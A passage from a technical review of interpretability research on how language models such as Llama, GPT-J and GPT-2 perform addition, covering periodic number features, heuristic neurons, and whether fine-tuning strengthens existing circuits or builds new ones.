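where h is the residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two weight vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. This architecture has multiplication built in, so Llama is a good place to look for the missing step.

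### Base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by researchers at Goodfire and several universities, studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The researchers found that the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six steps around the circle from August.

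They first used distributed alignment search to locate the step where the two inputs combine. This method looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the search succeeds, copying only those directions from another prompt changes the answer as if the month had changed. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting point or the number of steps with 93% to 99% accuracy on the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after it, they could swap the answer but could no longer reliably swap either input.

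Next they copied the answer directions from one task to another. Given the vector from "six months after August", the model tended to answer an ordinary addition prompt with 14. Across all the month prompts, it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. When they copied in the other direction, from 6 + 8 to a question about months, the model answered February. The patching also revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, so on those questions Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

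Llama's errors also suggest that it doesn't add months by moving around a circle, where passing December would be no harder than passing June. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those where the sum ran into the next year.

The results for weekdays are less clear. They made sense only after the researchers shifted the numbering so that Monday counted as 5, and the researchers say they don't know why Llama represents the days this way.

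### Steering and the 28 neurons

To test whether the periodic features control the answer, the researchers trained probes to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for each period, using only ordinary addition prompts. They then used these probes to edit the layer-18 vector on the other tasks. Suppose the prompt is "four months after March", whose sum is 7, and the target is 6. For each period T, the probes give the vector's current position on the circle, at some distance r from the centre. The edit moves it to

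(sine, cosine) = α·r·(sin(2π·6/T), cos(2π·6/T)),

and the model should now answer June instead of July.

Averaged over all prompts, the edits worked on all four tasks, but they used α = 10, which put the vector ten times as far from the centre of each circle as the model had. Even then, results varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The researchers suggest that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute. Edits this large show that the directions can control the answer, but are weaker evidence about how much the model relies on them at their normal strength.

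Removing neurons avoids this problem. The researchers selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors overlap most with the answer directions for addition, which is 0.2% of that layer's MLP. They then set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero and left the rest of the model intact:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in the layer-18 MLP | The 28 neurons removed | Guessing |
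|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, 1 to 12 months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

Removing the 28 neurons lowers addition accuracy by 70 percentage points, while removing the other 99.8% of the MLP lowers it by 8. The 8-point loss comes mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. The model still gets a quarter of its sums right without the 28 neurons, so other components can do some of the addition.

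The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 group is active for every fifth sum, and its output vector lies along the period-5 circle. Within a group, the output vectors add up to one that points roughly to the answer's residue. The period-2 group consists of two neurons with opposite effects. When the researchers removed both, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity, an error the period-2 feature should prevent.

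About 17 of the 28 neurons appear to multiply as the Clock algorithm requires. On the hours task, one factor in the neuron's activation depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. In one period-5 neuron, the first factor is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Their product therefore indicates a sum that also leaves a remainder of 1.

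On plain addition, though, each factor in all 28 neurons depends on both numbers. Such neurons can still produce products, as the squaring example shows, but the researchers did not show that these products sum to the trigonometric identities. They also caution that the mechanism may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B.

### Errors of exactly ten

Wrong answers give evidence of how a model adds without any intervention on the model. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-J and Phi-2 with four examples, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. If the errors were spread evenly, about 10% would be. Both models evidently tend to get the last digit right even when the size of the answer is wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also erred only by multiples of 10, but they are instruction-tuned, so they are not part of the pretrained baseline.

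Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same pattern in GPT-J with their own prompt. Of its incorrect numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. The low answers do not seem to come from failing to carry, because they were not especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute GPT-J's addition errors to the conversion to logits. The strongest wave in the logits usually has a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer also get high logits. The logits also slope downwards as numbers get larger, which explains why the model's wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

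Carrying seems to cause errors when a model writes its answer one digit at a time. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) examines the vector from which Qwen3-4B produces each digit when it adds three ten-digit numbers. These vectors form ten clusters, one for each possible digit, and within each cluster they are ordered by the carry from the columns to the right.

The model appears to represent the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 14 and 11, so they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. The correct carry is the whole part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this value with some noise and rounds it down. A true value of 0.98 can therefore become a carry of 1, making the digit one too high. Errors were indeed concentrated between neighbouring clusters. The single-token experiments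 on GPT-J and Llama don't involve this process, so their results may not extend to longer numbers.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, some of which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. In their account, many neurons each apply a simple rule, and the models produce the correct answer because more of these rules point to it.

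One example is 226 − 68 = 158. Llama-3-8B has a neuron that is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, and each raises the logit of 158 a little. A third group has no direct effect on the answer but passes a property of one operand, such as its last digit, to later layers.

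To find these neurons, they measured how much each one affects the answer in the 16 layers where the answer becomes readable, and kept the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%. This was enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. They sorted the neurons into five types, and 91% fitted at least one of them. Most of the types have a rough counterpart among the waves:

| Type of neuron | When it is active | Closest wave |
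|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 | A slow wave |
| Modulo | A number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 on division by 5 | A wave whose period is the divisor |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits match, such as a last digit of 8 | Period 10 for the last digit, 100 for the last two |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | None |
| Multiple results (division only) | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | None |

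Two experiments support the claim that the model depends on these neurons. In one, Nikankin and colleagues removed all neurons associated with one rule, such as an even first operand. Average accuracy fell by 29 points from 95% on problems that fit the rule, a larger drop than on problems that didn't. In the other, they found that removing neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not.

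They also traced the neurons through Pythia-6.9B's pretraining, using checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of neurons appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain at the end of pretraining already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics later replaced. This model therefore finishes pretraining with an arithmetic mechanism that has been developing for most of its training.

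The mechanism still fails often. In Llama-3-8B, slightly more neurons applied on average to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, so the failures don't come from a lack of rules. However, the neurons' combined effect on the correct answer's logit was lower for the problems it got wrong. Fine-tuning could in principle fix such failures by adjusting the strength of existing neurons.

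### One algorithm or many rules

Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see a definite algorithm. The neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* suggest that the two accounts partly describe the same mechanism. Each neuron in the period-5 group looks like a modulo heuristic by itself, but the group computes a position on a circle.

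The tests in the two studies also can't distinguish the accounts very well. To test whether a neuron follows the rule "the second operand ends in 8", Nikankin and colleagues count the problems that fit the rule, take the same number of problems on which the neuron is most active, and check that the two sets overlap by at least 60%. A neuron whose activation is a smooth wave of period 10 that peaks at 8 would pass with complete overlap, since it is most active on exactly those problems. A slow wave would similarly pass as a range rule.

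Conversely, a fit based on the helix would look moderately successful even if a neuron followed a sharp rule. For example, the activity of a neuron that responds only to numbers ending in 8 is mathematically a sum of waves of periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The helix includes periods 10, 5 and 2, which account for five ninths of the neuron's variation. The waves of periods 3.3 and 2.5 could distinguish a sharp rule from a smooth wave of period 10, because they are strong in the rule and absent from the smooth wave.

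A more substantial disagreement is about order. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a model that first builds the sum and then converts it to an answer. A neuron can be active for results between 150 and 180 only if the residual stream already contains some estimate of the result. The stages help explain where that estimate comes from, which the heuristics leave open. If the MLPs in the middle layers compute it, many of the "heuristics" in later layers may be individual neurons' contributions to the conversion step.

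However, some of the neurons don't fit a base-10 helix. Nikankin and colleagues found one for subtraction that is active when the result is a multiple of 8, and the number tokens it promotes most include 192, 384 and 288. Neurons for identical operands also have no obvious role in the Clock algorithm. And the 28 neurons come from a single layer, while the bag of heuristics covers 3,200 neurons in 16 layers. The evidence suggests that periodic neurons do much of the computation in addition, that other rules also contribute, and that the balance differs between models and operations.

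The heuristics are not limited to one kind of prompt. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for them in three Llama 3 models, using prompts written as symbolic sums, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, and the overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important in each layer.

They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the experiment mainly shows that the later layers can use it in either format.

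*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats Llama's addition circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, though one made up of several interacting circles. The circuit seems general, since the same neurons are used in four tasks. Calling it reliable is harder to justify, because the circuit on its own loses accuracy on large numbers and Llama often fails to convert a correct sum into a month.

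### Attention and MLPs in GPT-J and GPT-2-XL

In pretrained GPT-J, the MLPs compute the sum and attention mostly moves the inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar division in Llama-3-8B, where six attention heads are enough for addition. But in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention seemed to compute much of the modular part, since removing the high-frequency Fourier components from its outputs did far more damage than removing them from the MLPs. Fine-tuning may have moved this work from the MLPs to attention, but this comparison is between different models.

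GPT-J and GPT-2-XL differ in too many other ways to draw that conclusion. GPT-J has four times as many parameters but 28 layers instead of 48, and the two models were trained on different text. The tasks also differ, with numbers up to 99 for GPT-J and up to 260 for GPT-2-XL. Nobody has applied both methods to the same model before and after fine-tuning.

The two studies' different methods could explain the contrast. Kantamneni and Tegmark asked which components create the helix for a + b. Zhou and colleagues filtered Fourier components out of everything that attention adds to the residual stream, which may include the residues of the two operands that attention moves to the last position. If the MLPs in GPT-2-XL do the adding, this filter would still harm the result, because it would remove part of their input. Late attention heads that only copy a finished sum to the logits, like the five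 in GPT-J, would also make attention seem more important.

Both groups studied GPT-J. In Zhou and colleagues' Fourier analysis, the attention and MLP outputs of the prompted GPT-J had peaks at the same periods as those of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. But Zhou and colleagues did not run the filters on GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study GPT-2-XL, so the difference in the role of attention may come from the models, the methods or fine-tuning.

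## The view that fine-tuning strengthens a computation already present

GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B can add before anyone fine-tunes them on arithmetic, and many of their mistakes suggest a method that works but is imprecise. When GPT-J is wrong, it usually gets the last digit right and misses by ten. Llama often computes the correct sum but then gives the wrong month. Fine-tuning could therefore raise accuracy just by making the existing steps more reliable. If so, the same components should do the same jobs afterwards, the periodic features should fit their circles more closely, and the original model should be able to use activations copied from the fine-tuned one.

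### GPT-2-XL's number embeddings before and after

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues plot the Fourier spectrum of GPT-2-XL's number embeddings before and after fine-tuning. They find the familiar peaks in the fine-tuned embeddings and describe the patterns in pretrained embeddings, including those of RoBERTa and Phi-2, as similar. The peaks therefore come from pretraining. It is unclear whether fine-tuning made them higher, because the paper gives no figures for the difference.

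Even an exact comparison of the embeddings would do little to decide between this view and its main rival, that the layers learn to add during fine-tuning. Under both views, the embeddings should survive fine-tuning. The views differ about the 48 layers above them.

The plots are also not a causal test. One such test would be to restore the pretrained embeddings at the input of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, leave its layers and output matrix unchanged, and see whether it still gets 99.74% of the sums right. If it did, its accuracy would not depend on changes to the input embeddings. Zhou and colleagues do not report this test.

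### Amplified neurons in Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, studied the layers themselves. Their model was the original Llama-7B, which has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each. They score a neuron by how much its output vector v, scaled by its activation or "coefficient" m, raises the log-probability of the model's answer w:

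importance = log p(w | h + m·v) − log p(w | h).

Here h is the residual stream just before the MLP adds to it, and p is computed with the logit lens. Comparative neuron analysis computes this score for each neuron in two versions of a model, on the same prompt, and ranks the neurons by the difference between the two scores.

Yu and Ananiadou first compared Llama-7B with a copy that had one attention head in layer 17 set to zero, which reduced accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. For "3+5=", they used the comparison to find neurons in layers 19, 25 and 28 whose output vectors promote tokens such as "8" and "eight". Across one-digit addition and subtraction problems, removing the 99 top-ranked neurons for each problem eliminated every correct answer, while removing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 lowered accuracy by only 3.9%.

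They then trained 32 versions of the model on 18,000 two-digit problems covering all four operations. Each version had LoRA in a single attention layer. The original model scored 62.96% on the test set, which includes negative results such as 3 − 5 = −2 that it had not learned well. All 32 versions did better. With LoRA in layers 1 to 9 they reached about 90%, and the gains shrank as LoRA moved to later layers. For "3+5=", the coefficients of the three neurons were:

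| Neuron promoting "8" | Original | LoRA in layer 9 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 19 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Layer 25 | 8.4 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Layer 28 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The layer-25 neuron is more active in all five versions. The layer-19 neuron is more active in four, and LoRA in layer 20 cannot affect it because layer 20 comes after it. But the layer-28 neuron, which had the highest importance score in the original model, is less active in four of the five. Fine-tuning evidently shifts activity among existing neurons as well as increasing it.

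The increase is clearer in the averages over all cases. The coefficients of the ten most important neurons rose by 59% with LoRA in layers 1 to 9, by 53% in layers 10 to 16 and by 28% in layers 17 to 30. For the top 50 neurons, the increases were 42%, 29% and 2%. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that LoRA works by amplifying neurons that already promote the right answer.

The experiment's design makes some amplification almost inevitable. LoRA changed only one attention layer, so every MLP neuron kept its pretrained weights. The altered layer could affect the answer only by writing to the logits directly or by changing how strongly later, unaltered components responded.

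The form of the update may push in the same direction. LoRA replaces a layer's output Wx with

Wx + B(Ax),

where A and B are narrow matrices. In the narrowest case, rank 1, the added term is b·(a·x), which is always the same vector b, scaled by how far the input lies along a. An update like this has little room to build a new method of addition. It can easily turn up an existing neuron, though. If k is the neuron's input weight vector, its weighted sum grows by (a·x)·(k·b), so training only has to find a b that points along k. Full fine-tuning has far more freedom, and GPT-2-XL's fine-tuning was presumably of this kind, since Zhou and colleagues don't mention LoRA.

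A pruning experiment gives better evidence for the strengthening view, because its result could easily have contradicted that view. Yu and Ananiadou kept only the 5% of neurons in layers 17 to 31 that ranked highest in their comparison, then retrained LoRA in layer 9. The pruned model reached 82.3%, compared with 89.3% without pruning. When they kept the same number of random neurons instead, it reached only 17.1%. The fine-tuned model therefore depends on particular neurons that pretraining had already produced.

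None of these experiments measures periodic features. Yu and Ananiadou identified neurons by the tokens they promote, and a neuron that promotes "8" could represent one point on a circle of period 10 or follow a separate rule. Llama-7B also writes its answers one digit at a time, so such a neuron may help with any sum whose next digit is 8.

### Copying activations from a fine-tuned model into its base

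*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, the study of entity tracking, tests whether a base model can use a fine-tuned model's activations. Its prompts describe seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 82% for Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA, and FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same data without it.

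*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* identifies a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that matches the whole model's 66% accuracy when all other heads are fixed at their average outputs. In the fine-tuned models Goat and FLoat, the same 72 heads reach 73% and 72%, which is 89% and 88% of those models' full accuracy. With fine-tuned weights, the circuit is therefore more accurate than the whole original model. The circuits found separately in Goat and FLoat had 175 heads and roughly contained the original one.

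To find out which step had improved, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, but this method uses two models and one prompt:

1. Run the prompt through Goat and save the outputs of a chosen group of heads.
2. Run the same prompt through Llama-7B, replacing the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of Llama-7B finish the computation, and check whether it names the right object.
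4. Repeat for many prompts and for each group of heads.

Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy. Copying the heads that transmit the object's position also helped substantially. The models must therefore still represent this information in compatible ways, even though fine-tuning could have moved it to different directions in the residual stream.

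Copying the position heads from Goat into Llama-7B is more informative than copying the fetching heads. The fetching heads feed the logits directly, so copying them gives Llama-7B the result of nearly all of Goat's computation. Copying the position heads instead leaves Llama-7B's own later heads to find the object.

Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, but the task studied here was tracking objects in boxes. Their training included no box problems, so it did not directly push them to develop a new way of tracking objects, whereas every example in addition training rewards better addition. The circuit also consists only of attention heads, and the analysis leaves all the MLPs in place. Because MLPs do most of the adding in GPT-J and Llama, the same analysis could miss a new method of addition. The researchers caution that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models.

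### How to measure a sharper wave

The idea that fine-tuning "sharpens" periodic features needs a measure of sharpness. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, provide one possibility, a probe built entirely from sine waves. For a vector x from inside the model, it gives each candidate number n from 0 to 999 the score

score(n) = Σ over j of a(j) · sin(φ(j) + f(j)·n) · (w(j)·x).

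Each w(j)·x is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Training sets these weights and each wave's amplitude a, phase φ and frequency f. Every feature the probe reads must contribute a pure sine wave to the scores, so the probe works well only if the vector encodes the number in a compatible form.

Štefánik and colleagues trained such probes to read the correct result from prompts such as "The result of x₁ × x₂ is". In Llama-3.2-3B, the probes were more accurate on problems the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong. Their introduction presents this as proof that the precision of the sine pattern determines the model's accuracy, but in the results section they write only that it "may determine" it. The more cautious wording is better, because low probe accuracy can mean either that the sine pattern is imprecise or that the model has precisely encoded a wrong number.

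Some of their other results fit the strengthening view well. Llama-3.2-3B got only 5.9% of division problems right, but for 94.4% of its wrong answers, a probe on at least one layer could retrieve the correct result. The figure was 56.8% for wrong subtractions and 26.3% for wrong multiplications. These percentages may be too high, since the probes had many layers on which to succeed and could have learned to do part of the calculation themselves. But deleting a single layer that seemed to introduce errors also improved the model without any training in four of the six cases tried. One deletion raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, and all three deletions for division reduced errors, by 27% to 64%.

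They also tried to repair wrong answers by moving the activation h towards a vector e that the probe reads as the correct result:

new activation = α·h + (1 − α)·e.

At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that the method uses the known correct answer. It supplies the right number as well as a cleaner wave, so it can't show that the cleaner wave was what helped.

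Repairing the inputs avoids this problem, because knowing that a token means 93 does not reveal the sum. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that imprecise number embeddings explain some of open models' arithmetic errors, and that aligning those embeddings with the model's own sine pattern improves accuracy. If better inputs alone improve the answers, the later layers must already be able to use them. One model, OLMo 2 32B, deviated from the pattern.

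Researchers could use a sine probe to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. They would train the probe on the base model, freeze it, and apply it to the fine-tuned model on the same prompts. If the frozen probe became more accurate, the model would be using the old representation more precisely. If only a newly trained probe worked, the representation would have changed. Using only problems that both models answer correctly would avoid confusing a more precise sinusoidal representation with more correct answers.

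### Month arithmetic before and after fine-tuning

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report the most direct before-and-after measurement of periodic features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" *Arithmetic in the Wild* had shown that the model answers these questions using ordinary base-10 addition. The test set has 1,074 questions, with sums up to 96, but fine-tuning used only the questions with sums up to 24.

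Like that study, they measured the features with sine and cosine probes trained on plain addition. Each pair of probes projects a month question's layer-18 vector onto a plane, where it should lie on a circle at the angle for its sum. R² is the share of the points' variance that an ideal circle explains. After fine-tuning with LoRA, R² rose by an average of 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and by about 0.04 for other periods.

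The strengthening view predicts this rise in R², but higher accuracy could also explain it. The ideal position depends on the correct sum, so a vector at the wrong angle lowers R² even if it is exactly on the circle. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the model's accuracy, and more correct sums would raise R² without any circle becoming sharper. In layer 22, R² also rose at periods 14, 25 and 33, which were weak or absent in the base model, so fine-tuning may have added some features.

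Todd and colleagues also trained LoRA to improve the circles without ever using the correct months. For each starting month or number of months v, they took the average layer-18 position on each circle and trained the model to move it to

centre + radius · (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T)),

after rotating the ideal circle to match the model's own. They did this for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and only for the two inputs, not their sum. A second term in the loss controlled how widely the individual points were spread. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with giving the model solved examples:

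| Method | Sums 2–24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% | 36.3% |
| Four solved examples in the prompt | 95.1% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 44.4% |
| LoRA trained on answers, rank 1, layer 4 | 100.0% | 68.2% | 30.7% | 54.3% |
| LoRA trained on answers, rank 8, layer 3 | 100.0% | 78.0% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| LoRA trained on circles, rank 1, layer 4 | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
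| Full fine-tuning on answers | 100.0% | 78.5% | 42.2% | 63.2% |

The last two LoRA rows show the best settings Todd and colleagues found. When they chose settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both kinds of training averaged 62.8%.

Training on circles changed about 55,000 parameters in one early layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. All the later layers kept their pretrained weights but still turned the improved inputs into correct months, including for sums far outside the training range. The choice of circles mattered, since accuracy fell to 28.4% when the researchers used random planes and to 10.2% when they shuffled the positions. These results are hard to explain unless the base model already had most of the computation. The solved examples raised accuracy on small sums to 95.1% without training, which suggests the same thing for those sums.

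Cross-model patching complicates this explanation. When Todd and colleagues copied only the supervised circle coordinates from a fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 18, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised accuracy to 65.5% for the LoRA trained on answers and 68.9% for the one trained on circles.

These 16 directions mainly encode the sum. For the LoRA trained on answers, the researchers replaced each question's values in these directions with the average for all questions with the same sum, and accuracy was still 62.9%. When they instead averaged over questions with the same number of months to add, accuracy was only 38.5%. So the base model can convert a sum to a month fairly well given a good representation of the sum, and fine-tuning improved that representation.

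The failed patch is weaker evidence against periodic features than it may seem, because it copied circles for the inputs, while the R² measurements concerned circles for the sum. By the end of layer 18 the model has largely computed the sum, so cleaner input circles may have come too late to help. Todd and colleagues do not report a patch that copies only the sum's circles, which would directly test whether the sharpened features cause the improvement.

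Their second task gives more reason for caution. Llama-3.1-8B tracks the length of a line of text with a helix-like representation, which it uses to predict where the line will break. Fine-tuning on this task cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, but R² for the helix rose only from 0.69 to 0.73. Training directly on the helix raised R² to 0.93 but left a larger error of 7.3 characters. Evidently, a model can improve a great deal with little change in how well a helix fits its representation, and the closest fit does not necessarily give the lowest error.

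There seem to be no comparable measurements for reinforcement learning on arithmetic.

### When the base model may lack the computation

Llama-3.1-8B is a favourable case for the strengthening view because it adds well before fine-tuning. GPT-2-XL might not be one. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of their sums it could do before fine-tuning, with or without solved examples in the prompt. If it failed even with examples, and patching found no trace of the sum in its layers, fine-tuning would have little to strengthen.

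Fine-tuning also does not always produce a clear periodic representation of the sum. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-1B on addition with numbers of up to 15 digits. They then trained linear probes on the vector at the position where the answer begins, using pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The probes recovered the last digit of the first number with 87.0% accuracy and the last digit of the second with 98.1%, but the last digit of the sum with only 12.7% (chance is 10%). The model still got 94.4% of sums right within its training range, so it must compute the sum's last digit somewhere, perhaps at a later position or in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

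Barman and colleagues made the sum's last digit readable by adding Fourier-based number features to the token embeddings and training with extra losses that rewarded the model for encoding properties such as digits and carries. The probe's accuracy on the sum rose to 84.8%. The model's accuracy on sums within the training range rose only to 97.7%, and on numbers three or four digits longer than any in training it was still just 0.1%.

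They give no probe results for Llama-3.2-1B before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether ordinary training weakened an existing representation of the sum, left it unchanged or started from a model that had none. In any case, a model can become good at addition without the periodic representation of the sum that Todd and colleagues saw improve in Llama-3.1-8B.

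## The view that fine-tuning builds a new computation on inherited features

To predict ordinary text, a model constantly needs good vectors for numbers, because dates, prices and quantities affect which words come next. It seldom has to add two numbers, so it could finish pretraining with well-organised number vectors but no dependable way to combine them. If so, pretrained embeddings should help even a network whose other weights start out random.

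### Pretrained embeddings in a random network

Zhou and colleagues tested this by training two versions of GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on the sums they had used for GPT-2-XL. One version started with random weights throughout. The other started with the pretrained token embeddings, which they froze, and random values for all other weights. Both versions went through the training set 700 times, with a learning rate that fell from 0.00005 to zero.

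The fully random network got 53.95% of the test sums right, while the network with pretrained embeddings got 100% and learned much faster. The result held across five random seeds. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two GPT-2-XL networks, which differed in learning rate and length of training. Since none of its attention or MLP layers came from pretraining, the network with pretrained embeddings must have learned how to combine the numbers during the 700 training passes.

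It probably did not have to learn how to read out the answer, though. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output by default, and Zhou and colleagues used default settings, so the frozen matrix was almost certainly used for both. That matrix already arranged the possible answers by last digit and size, whereas the fully random network had to develop its own arrangement while learning to add.

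*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes an experiment with the opposite design, which shows how much the readout can matter. The attention and MLP layers of two-layer transformers were frozen at random values, and only the token embeddings and output matrix were trained. This gave 100% test accuracy on modular addition, and the learned embeddings formed circles. Training the embeddings alone gave 1.2%, and training the output matrix alone gave 0.4%. Random layers evidently have enough nonlinearity for addition if the embeddings and output matrix are both fitted to them. In GPT-2-small, the embeddings and output matrix were fixed, and the layers were fitted to them instead. Locating the addition in the layers is therefore a little misleading, since it depends on how the layers work together with the embeddings and output matrix.

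Zhou and colleagues also examined the Fourier spectra of GPT-2-small's layer outputs. Most attention and MLP layers had periodic outliers when the model used pretrained embeddings, but none did without those embeddings. They concluded that the network had learned to use the Fourier features. But the shared matrix could produce those peaks by itself, as in GPT-2-XL, so the accuracy is much better evidence than the spectra. Filtering out the fast waves would test the conclusion directly, but they report filter results only for GPT-2-XL.

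It is also unclear which property of the embeddings made the difference. GPT-2's number vectors cluster by size and by whether the number is a multiple of 10, so they contain more than waves. They also have a particular typical length. In addition, Zhou and colleagues froze these vectors but trained the ones in the fully random network. The paper lacks three useful controls: assigning the pretrained vectors to the wrong numbers, removing only the fast waves, and freezing random vectors.

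The size of the benefit may also depend on the network. GPT-2-XL reached 94.44% from random weights, so better embeddings could have added at most about 6 percentage points, compared with 46 in GPT-2-small. The two from-scratch runs also used different learning rates, and GPT-2-small might have done better with another one.

### Moving embeddings between networks

Researchers have run similar transplants on modular addition. Small networks often "grok" this task, which means that they memorize the training examples first and only much later begin to get new ones right. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, used this delay to compare four ways of representing the numbers from 0 to 112 in a feed-forward network that adds modulo 113:

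| Representation | Progress on new examples |
|---|---|
| One separate coordinate for each number | Long delay, then a sudden jump |
| Binary digits | Gradual, without a sharp jump |
| Sines and cosines with periods that fit 113 | Perfect as soon as the network fits the training data |
| Vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Long delay, then a sudden jump |

The waves removed the delay completely, as expected if finding good number vectors is the hard part of learning to add. But the OpenAI vectors, from a model trained on text, did not help. This is probably because features learned from text have decimal periods, which don't work when sums wrap around at 113. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which becomes 17, so a network that added the period-10 angles correctly would give a last digit of 0 instead of 7. Ordinary addition has no wraparound, so waves of any period add correctly.

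*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 188 training runs, mostly on modular arithmetic. It finds that whether built-in features let a network generalize depends on whether they belong to the right family for the task. Inherited decimal features should therefore help more with ordinary sums than with arithmetic in general.

Xu and colleagues also developed a way to obtain suitable embeddings without designing them. They train a small network until it does moderately well, take its embedding matrix A, and give the larger network the embeddings A·B, where B is a random matrix that converts the vectors to the right width. Both A and B remain trainable. In one test, they took A from a three-layer feed-forward network with only 30% test accuracy and used it in an eight-layer transformer. Training both networks took about 74 seconds of computing, compared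 with 393 seconds for the transformer alone.

The small network had no attention layers, and none of its other weights went into the transformer. The transformer therefore had to learn how to combine the embeddings, and it did so about five times faster because the embeddings were good. Embeddings taken from the small network before it began to generalize did not give the transformer the same benefit.

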